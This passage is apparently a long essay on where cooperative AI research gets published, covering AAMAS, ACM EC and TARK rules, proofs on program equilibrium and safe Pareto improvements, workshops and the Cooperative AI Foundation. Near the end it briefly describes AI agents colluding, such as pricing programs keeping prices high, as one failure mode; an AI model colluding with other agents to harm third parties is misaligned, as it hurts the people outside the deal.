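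The route for papers that AAAI has rejected is older. It started in 2024, when AAMAS accepted five papers through it. In 2026 AAMAS accepted 19 of 37, about twice the main track's rate, as one would expect from papers that had already done fairly well at AAAI. AAMAS's *Last Call for the AAAI Track* (2025) requires authors to send all their AAAI reviews, highlight every change, and explain how they dealt with the criticisms. The deadline was almost six weeks after the main one, which gave authors time to hear from AAAI first.

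This track is too small to change the field much, and it bars any paper with a score below "weak reject", which excludes some of the papers that might need it most. A paper with a proof about bargaining is ineligible if one AAAI reviewer rejects it outright for having no experiments, even if the other two admire the proof. A paper that all three reviewers found slightly disappointing can still qualify.

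Authors rejected by NeurIPS can quickly resubmit to AAMAS without a special track. In 2026, NeurIPS decisions were due a week before the AAMAS abstract deadline and two weeks before the paper deadline. That is enough time to reformat a paper and answer some criticisms, but hardly enough to connect it to a literature its authors have never read. Quick resubmissions could bring AAMAS more of the papers that La Malfa and colleagues complain about.

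For 2027, AAMAS is adding a second archival volume called Findings, modeled on ACL's. AAMAS explains that one highly selective volume can't hold all the sound and useful work. Papers that miss the main proceedings will be considered automatically for Findings, at the same length, and their authors will present them as posters. This could help papers on cooperation that reviewers find correct but unexciting. Because Findings is archival, it also has a drawback for authors who would rather try another conference. They can opt out, but only on the submission form, before they have seen any reviews.

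## Proofs and journals at economics and computation venues

ACM EC lets authors wait until after acceptance to choose between publishing the full paper and publishing a one-page abstract, which allows them to publish the full paper in a journal later. This choice should suit cooperation research that relies on long proofs, although several of the best-known papers of this kind have appeared elsewhere.

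### What EC and TARK ask for

In 2026, ACM EC allowed 18 pages of main text, twice as many as NeurIPS, plus an appendix of any length. The main text had to outline the key ideas, and the whole submission had to include everything "necessary for an expert to fully verify the central claims". Authors therefore couldn't leave out a proof for lack of space. Reviewers decided how much of the appendix to read, so a proof placed there could go unread.

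EC reviewers judge significance, originality, relation to earlier research, technical quality and exposition. Unlike ICML's scoring guide, these criteria don't mention evaluation, so a purely theoretical paper doesn't obviously fall short on any of them. But EC also covers empirical work. Its 25 topics include econometrics, laboratory experiments and field experiments, and it encourages authors who have code and data to submit them.

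EC's list of topics doesn't include cooperative AI, but several of the topics could cover parts of the 2020 agenda. A paper on commitments between software agents could go under contract design. One on institutions might fit mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. Information design, which deals with what players get to know, is relevant to communication. EC also lists bounded rationality and the economic aspects of learning algorithms and language models, so agents that learn or make mistakes are within its scope. The list doesn't show how many such papers EC receives or accepts.

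ACM EC reviews papers in two rounds. At least two people review each paper in the first round, and papers that advance get at least one more review. Authors submitted on 9 February 2026 and heard about the first round on 26 March, so those rejected then had almost six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline. The others got a final decision on 18 May, too late for NeurIPS that year. They could answer reviewers' questions and correct factual errors, but ACM EC told them not to dispute subjective judgments or promise changes. Authors therefore have little chance to change the mind of a reviewer who finds their model of bargaining unrealistic.

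AAMAS lets authors choose an area for their paper, but in 2026 EC stopped letting them choose a track. Software now assigns each paper to one of thirteen track chairs and to its reviewers, partly based on the alternative venues that authors name. EC tells authors to pick venues "whose methodology is most appropriate for the submission" and gives a group of four theoretical computer science conferences as an example. A proof about contracts could therefore go to computer scientists, who may want to know how quickly an algorithm can find a good contract, or to economists, who may care more about whether the model is convincing. This is a sensible way to find competent reviewers, but it also lets the norms of other venues influence decisions at EC.

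EC's rules on journals are unusually generous for a computer science conference. Authors may submit a paper to EC while a journal is considering it, if the journal hasn't yet accepted it or asked for revisions. After EC accepts the paper, they can have their reviews sent to one of its partner journals. Five journals of the American Economic Association joined the scheme in 2026. At the Econometric Society's journals, which include *Econometrica*, editors may consult the EC reviewers, and authors don't have to answer every comment. None of the journals guarantees acceptance. Authors who choose the one-page abstract still can't submit the work to another archival conference.

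TARK asks for shorter papers that interest a wider audience. Its 2025 call limited papers to ten pages, with proofs in an optional appendix, so that reviewers could form an opinion quickly. It strongly preferred topics of interest to several disciplines, from computer science and economics to philosophy and linguistics, and expected authors to explain why their result matters. A correct proof that only specialists can appreciate would therefore be at a disadvantage. TARK also allows authors to name themselves on submissions, while EC requires anonymity.

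### Programs that read each other

The theory of program equilibrium is a good example of cooperation research that depends on proof. Suppose that two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, once, with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the programs can't see each other, both owners do best by submitting one that defects, and each gets 1. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each program read the other's code before it chooses. An owner can then submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later researchers named this program CliqueBot.

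If both owners submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. If A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's CliqueBot defects. A then gets 1 if the new program also defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so A has no reason to switch. The same is true of B, so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's proof works for any prisoner's dilemma because it depends only on the order of the payoffs.

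The proof is only a few lines long, but no experiment could replace it, because A could try any of infinitely many programs.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither owner can get more than 1 against such a program. Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, a "folk theorem". Any combination of strategies can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least as much as they could if everyone else tried to keep their payoff down, which in this game is 1. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability p. A gets 3p, and B gets 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. If p is one third, A gets 1 and B gets about 4.3. Two programs can enforce even this lopsided arrangement by defecting whenever the other program's text is not what they expect. The theorem therefore proves that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't determine which kind of cooperation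 the owners will agree on.

### Making cooperation less fragile

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls Tennenholtz's solution "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a single space will defect against each other. Independent developers will rarely write identical programs, even if they all want to cooperate.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by using mathematical logic to make cooperation depend on what a program can prove about its opponent's behaviour, so the two programs' source code need not match. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a later version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which searches for a proof, up to a set length,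 that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Nobody can exploit DupocBot, provided that its logical system proves only true statements. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so it never gets the lone cooperator's payoff of 0, and its opponent never gets more than 3. Two copies of DupocBot also cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. This is less obvious, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. But if there is a short enough proof that they both cooperate, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement that they both cooperate true. Löb's theorem says that a logical system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The result for DupocBot uses a version of the theorem for proofs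 of limited length.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote out this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and settled an open problem about how DupocBot fares against a related program. For a conference that requires verifiable claims, computer-checked proofs could save reviewers much work, though they would still have to decide whether the definitions describe a situation worth studying.

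Oesterheld's own solution is simpler. The program cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but every step has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the average length is 100. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

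With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q against this program gets an average of

1.04 + 2.95q − 0.99q².

The total is 1.04 for an opponent that always defects, about 2.27 for one that cooperates half the time, and 3 for one that always cooperates. It increases throughout the range from q = 0 to q = 1, so no opponent can do better than to cooperate, however its code is written.

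Most of this work appeared outside the main machine learning conferences. Tennenholtz published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, now one of EC's partner journals. Oesterheld published in *Theory and Decision*, and the version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*; neither journal is an EC partner. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which studies programs like Oesterheld's, thanks reviewers at AAAI and notes that a version of the paper by Bárász and colleagues appeared at an AAAI workshop. This list covers only a few influential papers, and their authors may never have submitted them to NeurIPS or ICML. Still, it suggests that someone who reads only machine learning proceedings could miss much of the theory of commitment between programs.

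### Safe Pareto improvements

Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the owners still have the problem of choosing between equilibria. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) found a way to make every player better off, or at least no worse off, without solving this problem.

In the example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. Each representative can send an army or only a political leader. Sending an army is always better for the country that sends it, so the representatives will normally send armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries don't know how likely war is, but they can still agree to forbid armies and tell their representatives to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each cell of the table lists country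 A's payoff first and B's second.

| Representatives' choices | Armed game | Value the representatives are told to use in the unarmed game | Real value to the countries of the unarmed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives now face the same game as before under different names, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Otherwise, they get what they would have gotten anyway. Suppose, for example, that each representative would have demanded the desert with probability one quarter, which is an equilibrium of the armed game. War then has a probability of 1/16, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need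 to know these probabilities to see that the agreement can't make them worse off.

The main theorem generalises this reasoning. A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on an old one exactly when every outcome of the old game corresponds to outcomes of the new one that are at least as good for all the players. To work out which outcomes correspond, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They prove that finding such improvements is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient for every large game. They also show how the countries could enforce the agreement with programs that read each other's code.

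The AAMAS paper has no experiments and leaves the full proofs to an online version "for lack of space". AAMAS reviewers were evidently willing to accept a theoretical paper on cooperation, though the published version doesn't show what they asked for. The short format also has risks. In the AAMAS version, war costs each country 5, and Oesterheld and Conitzer say that both armed options are strictly better than both unarmed ones. This isn't quite true, because a country whose opponent makes an armed demand loses 5 whether its own demand is armed or unarmed. The slip is harmless because refraining with an army still beats both unarmed options, and a longer draft that December fixes it by using a cost of 3. The draft also covers improvements that need only one player to change its representative's instructions. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent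 Systems* in 2022.

The theory has since spread across several conferences. At TARK, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) published *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, which is also entirely theoretical. They studied when someone choosing a game for others to play can tell that one game is a safe improvement on another. They showed that this problem is hard in general, but that a few simple rules of inference find every safe improvement under the most natural assumptions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, published at AAMAS, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) proved that when players use programs that can renegotiate, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs.

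Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a paper at AAAI in 2026, studied improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards. Their *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) proposes comparing methods by how often they find safe improvements in randomly generated games, a kind of test that machine learning reviewers would recognise. One of its new methods lets players pay each other. In a version of Chicken, a game in which each of two players hopes the other will give way, this method moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash gives each player −2 instead of −9. The payments are funded by a profitable outcome that players would never reach in normal play because it requires one of them to make a foolish choice. In the random games, the new methods, particularly payments, produced larger and more frequent improvements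 than earlier methods.

This is close to a benchmark, since later methods can compete on the score. But the score measures how often an improvement is mathematically possible, not whether real agents behave as the theory assumes. The assumption that agents play equivalent games the same way is doubtful for language models, given how differently they handled the fishing and rubbish versions of GovSim. A model that behaves differently when a game is about leaders instead of armies could make the countries' agreement worse than no agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate a similar objection and reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game. This keeps the theorem true, but it then applies to fewer games. An experiment could measure how serious the problem is by giving the same representatives both versions of many games.

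### Similarity at NeurIPS

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the main track at NeurIPS, combines a theory of this kind with machine learning experiments. Instead of each other's code, the agents see a single number that indicates how different they are. This is more realistic, since companies seldom publish all the details of their systems. It is also easier for a neural network, which would otherwise have to take in another network at least as large as itself.

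In the paper's simplest example, a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are the same as in the table for CliqueBot. Each owner chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the agents always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A's agent cooperates 80% of the time. But B's agent also observes a larger difference and cooperates only 90% of the time. A player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself, so A's average payoff falls from 3 to 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2, or 2.9.

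The paper proves another folk theorem, in which similarity, suitably measured, can support every outcome that full access to the code can. The proof allows some contrived measures, including one that is zero only when the opponent follows one particular policy, which is much like CliqueBot. A more useful theorem applies to symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, and to measures that meet several conditions, such as never rating another agent as closer than an exact copy. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must then give both players the same payoff. This rules out lopsided deals like the one in which B gets 4.3 and A gets 1.

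The researchers trained neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes skill. Full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. When the networks started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

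The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they began to train against each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also warns that practice against random opponents may not prepare an agent for trained opponents that don't cooperate. The results are good evidence that learners can, with help, find these equilibria in one artificial game.

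The similarity paper may include experiments more because of its subject than because NeurIPS reviewers required them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's papers at AAMAS and TARK had no experiments, which could suggest that the venue made the difference. Both also worked on the similarity paper, so the contrast is less likely to come from a difference in taste. But a paper that promises an easier route for machine learning has to test whether machines can learn it, wherever it is published, and the introduction presents the experiments as an answer to that question.

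### Game theory and its critics

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) argues that the field's theoretical foundations are "most naturally established with a game-theoretic approach", though it accepts that researchers can also study cooperation through experiments or human behaviour. Its case for theory is that advanced AI agents will differ from people in ways that game theory has barely considered. For example, owners can copy an AI agent, publish its code, or run it in a simulation that it can't distinguish from the real world.

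They illustrate the value of theory with a game in which two agents provide parts of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either could get 10 by choosing 6, and if both choose 6, either could gain by choosing 5. The same reasoning leads down to 0, where each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus an arbitrarily small part of the payoff without changing the result.

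An experiment might find that two particular agents provide bad service, but the analysis explains why and predicts the same result for other agents that learn only from their own payoffs. It also shows that giving each agent almost the right goal is not enough. These are strong reasons to start with theory, at least when the game is simple enough to solve.

Experimental researchers have good reason to object that such models leave out the hardest part. The agents in Leibo and colleagues' video games had to learn to cooperate, but in the theory of program equilibrium, cooperation is usually a single action that a programmer can write into the code. Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that the theory "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". It relies on rational designers to choose the right program.

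In the similarity experiments, cooperative equilibria existed in all 26 runs without preparation, but the networks never found them. An agent gains nothing from cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same, so ordinary learning cannot get started. Hutter had earlier found a similar failure when simple programs could read each other's code, although LOLA, which accounts for the opponent's learning, did reach cooperation. A proof only that cooperation was possible would have been correct but could have left readers far too optimistic.

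Game theory can also mispredict how people behave. In the trust game, one player can give money to another, who receives three times the amount and may return some of it. The standard analysis predicts that the second player will keep everything and that the first will therefore give nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people in experiments generally give money in both roles. They may worry about their reputations or think that keeping the money is wrong, and the standard model includes neither concern.

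The complaint about bounded reasoning is only partly fair. DupocBot can search only for proofs of limited length, and both EC and TARK list bounded rationality among their topics. However, a limit on computing effort is much easier to put into a theorem than the mistakes language models make when someone retells a familiar problem as a different story. Theorists need experiments to identify these mistakes before they can model them.

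Some of the newest work combines proofs with simulations. Besides their computer-checked proofs, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations in which programs had only partial information about each other and the more successful ones gradually spread. More information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in the populations that emerged. Combining the two methods usually takes a wider range of skills than using either alone, and the similarity paper drew on both communities. One of its authors, Jakob Foerster, had introduced LOLA five years earlier.

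## Workshops, position papers and reports

Oesterheld and Conitzer presented their paper on safe Pareto improvements at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, before it came out at AAMAS in 2021. They could do both because the workshop was non-archival and posted accepted papers online only as reports.

That freedom makes unfinished ideas worth submitting. An archival conference will probably reject a half-finished idea, and acceptance could be worse, because the weak version then becomes the official one. At a workshop, the researcher risks very little and may learn what an economist or a roboticist thinks is wrong with the idea. Reviewers can be generous, since a paper accepted by mistake takes up only a poster space. The 2020 workshop also decided on papers in four weeks, while the conference that hosted it took four to five months.

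A workshop paper usually counts for less on a CV, so authors who want an academic job generally have to publish the work again under another venue's norms. Workshops can therefore widen the range of ideas people discuss without changing what appears in the proceedings.

### The NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021

Graepel and colleagues invited papers on ten topics, including commitment problems, negotiation, trust, institutions and market design. Their call covered all four capabilities in the 2020 agenda. They didn't ask for any particular kind of evidence, but they did use the host conference's format of about eight pages in NeurIPS style, with authors' names hidden.

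Two of the five main speakers, Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus, were researchers in multi-agent systems. James Fearon, a political scientist, spoke about the difference between playing games and designing them. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, discussed the norms behind cooperation, and William Isaac of DeepMind asked whether cooperation could make AI fairer. The panel included Michael Wooldridge, who later co-wrote the position paper in which he and his co-authors accused language-model researchers of neglecting multi-agent systems research.

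According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), the second workshop had two themes: how to make cooperation worthwhile for agents whose interests differ, and how agents can coordinate once it is. These correspond roughly to mixed-motive and common-payoff settings. The organisers again promised speakers from political science, economics and law, but of the six invited speakers, only Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, came from outside computing. The topics were more varied than the speakers' fields, and one computer scientist spoke on the use of randomness in democracy. A mentoring scheme also paired junior researchers with senior ones for feedback on their methods and papers.

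The workshops accepted 26 papers in 2020 and 35 in 2021. Their titles, though only a rough guide to the papers' evidence, suggest that experiments dominated. In 2020, about eight papers were mainly mathematical, most of the rest trained or tested agents, and none looks like an essay. At least four were about how a machine can learn what a person wants, which would count as alignment under the 2020 agenda. The 2021 list has a few papers closer to essays, including a review of open problems, a taxonomy of how road users resolve conflicts, and a paper arguing that agents may fail to cooperate because they follow different standards of fairness. Another 2021 paper proposed a fairer way to assign peer reviewers.

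Both workshops accepted papers on bargaining or social dilemmas, and each named four best papers. None of the eight winners was mainly about agents whose interests partly conflict, even though that was one of the 2021 workshop's two themes. In three of the 2020 winners, the agents shared a goal, such as preparing a meal or helping a person with housework. In the fourth, agents learned from more expert ones. Two of the 2021 winners were about fully cooperative problems, one was about teams facing an opponent, and one was about passing knowledge between generations.

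Eight prizes is a small number, and the shared-goal papers may have been better. But these workshops had no archival rule to discourage authors, and their call for papers welcomed mixed-motive work. If the same preference appeared even there, the formal rules of the main conferences can't be its only cause. The workshops drew on many of the same people, so their reviewers may have brought the main conferences' tastes with them. The reviewers would have known the subject well, but they were not outsiders. Fifteen of the 49 people credited with reviewing in 2020 were also authors of accepted papers, which is normal in a small field.

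Some of the accepted papers went on to a range of venues. One showed how players who each try to reduce their regret can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each player has good reason to follow a mediator's private advice. It also appeared in the main NeurIPS programme that month and won a best paper award, so the work was already finished when it was presented at the workshop. A paper on a program that plays the board game Diplomacy without negotiation appeared at ICLR in 2021. The entirely theoretical paper on safe Pareto improvements went to AAMAS and then to a journal. An experiment on whether people cooperate more when programs act for them appeared in *Scientific Reports*, a general science journal, in 2022.

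These destinations fit the idea that venues sort papers by the kind of evidence they present, but four papers with easily traced histories can't show what usually happened. The two lists contain only 61 papers, so someone could trace them all and check whether the mixed-motive ones took longer to publish or ended up outside machine learning.

Workshop papers can also have influence without later being published elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 workshop paper on machines that assist several people at once, and the 2021 paper on standards of fairness. Both citations give the year of the workshop, which suggests that no later version has replaced either paper.

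### From a workshop to a foundation

The people behind the workshops also built the Cooperative AI Foundation. It began with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Four of the nine organisers of the 2020 workshop became trustees and two became advisers. Four of the five organisers of the 2021 workshop are advisers.

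The Cooperative AI Foundation originally planned to keep running workshops at major conferences, including IJCAI, AAAI, AAMAS and NeurIPS, which would have taken the subject to communities with different expectations. It also planned to fund research, and identified new benchmark environments and measures of cooperative success as infrastructure the field needed. The foundation was therefore trying both to supply what machine learning reviewers ask for and to give researchers a venue outside main-conference review.

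By 2024, much of the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) work took place away from conferences. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) lists a second summer school, a retreat for senior researchers, new grants worth £657,000 and a first round of PhD fellowships, as well as a contest at NeurIPS. 74% of the summer school's attendees said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in the field. This is weak evidence of an effect, since they had chosen to attend and their motivation may not last.

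The change probably happened because workshops mostly reach people who already have a paper to present. A summer school can reach students before they choose a subject, and a fellowship can support them for years while they work on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reports that the 2025 school brought more than 65 students and early-career professionals to Marlow in England. A summer school can also welcome a wider range of work than most conference tracks would. At the 2026 school, teams could design theoretical, empirical or policy projects, or research tools, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026).

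The fellowship has become more selective. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants in the second round, or about 6%, compared with 16 from 150 in the first. It gives the rise in applications as 35%, but from Tilli's figure of 150 the rise would be 60%. The foundation judged applicants on the likely impact of their research, their academic record and their commitment to multi-agent problems. Most of the new fellows study computer science or machine learning, but they include a statistician and a cognitive scientist. Their benefits include a budget for attending conferences. Most will presumably need to publish at conferences too, so the fellowship may change who enters the field without freeing them from conference publishing norms.

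The foundation held its online seminars less regularly. It lists seven between January and May 2022, then none until June 2025. Fifteen more took place by November 2026, including one by Nathaniel Sauerberg on safe Pareto improvements, an idea the first workshop had featured more than five years earlier.

### Competing for a room

Official workshops also have to pass a selection process. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports 247 proposals for 44 places, a success rate of 18%, which is lower than the rate for papers at the same conference. Neu and Paquette chose the workshops themselves, without outside reviewers. They reduced the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, then grouped similar topics and made the final cuts partly on "personal taste as scientists".

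At least 60 of the proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and ICML accepted only a handful of them to leave room for other subjects. A proposal on cooperation between language-model agents would therefore have faced far more competitors than one on wireless networks, so the interest in agents could have hurt its chances. The accepted list still includes workshops on game-theoretic learning and on pluralistic alignment, which is about serving people whose values differ.

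The foundation's own event that summer was outside this competition. The foundation and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, held a one-day meeting on AI and democracy in a Seoul hotel on 5 July 2026, five days before the official workshops began. Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* describes it as a "satellite workshop" with about 50 invited participants, including AI researchers and people who run democratic projects. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it. These conditions are good for frank discussion between professions, but outsiders can't check claims that nobody may attribute, and an author new to the field couldn't simply submit a paper. Earlier in the year, the foundation co-hosted a social event at ICLR on cooperation, commitment devices and collusion among agents.

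Other groups ran workshops closer to the 2020 model. In 2025, EDAI covered evolutionary approaches to cooperation, and two of its organisers had co-written the 2020 workshop paper about programs acting for people. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI chose 16 papers for talks. At least three of them introduced benchmarks, including one for cooperation between coding agents. Authors often submit benchmarks even when they are free to submit almost anything, perhaps because they plan to send them to a main conference next.

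The Games, Agents and Incentives Workshop (GAIW) at AAMAS has lasted longer than the NeurIPS series and met for the eighth time in May 2026. It merged several older workshops, including CoopMAS, AMEC and EXPLORE, that had covered different areas where AI and economics overlap. GAIW is organized around particular methods, mainly game theory and social choice, while the NeurIPS workshops focused on the problem of cooperation and welcomed any useful method. Authors submitting to GAIW can assume that reviewers know what an equilibrium is, but an anthropologist's study of how villages share water would probably have been a better fit for NeurIPS in 2020.

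GAIW's organisers publish no formal proceedings and encourage authors to submit preliminary work and papers they intend to send elsewhere. They also accept papers from the previous year's conferences if the authors say where the work appeared. In 2026, authors heard back on 20 March, almost seven weeks before the NeurIPS deadline, so they had time to revise their papers in response to game theorists' comments before machine learning reviewers saw them. The organisers award prizes for the best presentations, judged partly on how well the speaker engages the audience and handles discussion. This rewards researchers for explaining ideas to people who may not share their assumptions.

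### Papers that argue for a view

Four conferences offer an archival place for papers that make an argument without a new theorem or experiment.

| Track | Length | Authors' names | What the track asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS Blue Sky Ideas | 4 pages | Hidden | A vision that goes well beyond the next step |
| AAAI senior member presentations | 2–6 pages and a talk | Shown | A broad view from an established researcher |
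| ICML position papers | As in the main track | Hidden | A clear position, with replies to opposing views |
| NeurIPS position papers | 9 pages | Hidden | A well-argued contribution to a current debate |

AAMAS's *Last Call for Blue Sky Ideas* offers freedom from the "result-oriented standards" of the conference's main track. Reviewers still assess relevance, novelty, grounding in earlier research, likely impact and rigour. Submissions should draw on older foundational work and consider ideas from the last three years. A paper about agents forming contracts would therefore need to address both the old literature on negotiation and recent work on language models.

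AAAI (2025) limits its track to researchers who are well past their doctorates and have an international reputation. They can propose a link between two fields, summarize an area critically, or suggest a new direction for research. Conitzer and Oesterheld published their case for game-theoretic foundations through this track in 2023. Kate Larson, a co-author of the 2020 agenda, co-chaired the track for the 2026 conference. A doctoral student with a similar idea would normally need a senior researcher as first author and speaker, or would have to submit to the main track, where AAAI (2026) accepted about 17.5% of papers.

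ICML introduced position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. ICML requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and every paper must have a section on opposing views. Reviewers don't have to agree with the position, but they also judge whether the paper identifies practical steps and who should take them. For example, an author might argue that companies should let their purchasing agents read each other's code. A proof that this makes cooperation possible could support the argument, but at ICML the author would also need to answer the objection that it exposes trade secrets and say which companies should go first.

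The same paper might have done badly at NeurIPS in 2025. The position paper track received 657 submissions and rejected 140 of them without a full review, according to NeurIPS (2025). After withdrawals, 496 were left, and the track accepted 40, or 8%, compared with about 25% in the main track. In *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (2025), the organisers explain that they wanted to give each accepted paper more publicity. They also turned down some excellent technical papers because the subject needed specialist knowledge that "might limit broader engagement" or because the paper was too focused on methods. This is unusually direct evidence that a venue's norm of preferring subjects with a wide audience affected which good papers got in. An argument about the assumptions behind program equilibrium would have had a much smaller audience than the critique of language-model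 agents by La Malfa and colleagues, which was accessible to almost anyone who builds such agents.

The next year, NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged that many people had seen a bias against technical subjects and that it might have drawn too many reviewers from certain fields. It began to recruit reviewers jointly with the other tracks, put more weight on the quality of the argument, and explicitly welcomed subjects that interest only part of the community. The 2026 call accepts reasoning, experiments and syntheses of other research as support, and allows methods from any discipline.

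NeurIPS also restored discussion between authors and reviewers. In 2025 it had replaced this with a survey of authors, partly because the organisers feared that authors might bully reviewers. About 35% of that year's reviewers didn't respond. The format was meant for timely arguments, but decisions came later than planned, and some authors missed the deadlines of other conferences as a result.

Arguments are also easier than experiments to produce with a language model, and the 2026 track required people to write their papers substantially themselves. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026) reports that NeurIPS planned to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for breaking this rule. Those figures imply about 970 submissions in total, almost 50% more than in 2025. If reviewers come to suspect any paper without data, honest essay writers will suffer too.

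### Why agendas appear as reports

None of these tracks suits a long research agenda. The main text of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is 48 pages long, more than five times the NeurIPS limit, and much of it organises other people's findings. NeurIPS excludes literature reviews from its position track, and main-track papers need a new contribution that reviewers can check. The Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks* in February 2025 as its first technical report. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had also appeared as a long report, and Dafoe and colleagues followed it with a short article in *Nature* for a wider audience.

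Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss a possible joint gain. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when pricing programs keep prices high. The attention to collusion is an important addition to the 2020 agenda, which concentrated on the skills agents need to cooperate. Seven risk factors, including private information, commitment problems and weak security, can contribute to these failures.

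The report illustrates the risks with 13 case studies, ranging from petrol prices in Germany to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A conference paper would have room for one or two. Readers of the collection can see that commitment and security problems may interact, which would be hard to notice in separate papers at AAMAS and a security conference.

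Three of the case studies are new experiments, and they show what conference review might have added. In one, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to move right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to move left, which the report gives as the Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the design almost guaranteed it, because the researchers had taught the two models incompatible rules, as in the warehouse corridor example.

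It is harder to say whether capable agents would solve the problem by talking. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can coordinate if one announces its plan and the rest follow. A reviewer could have asked them to let the cars exchange one message and measure how much of the 77.5% failure rate remained. They present the experiment as an illustration of a risk, not an estimate of how common it is, which is a fair defence. But readers may still remember the failure rate without the set-up that produced it.

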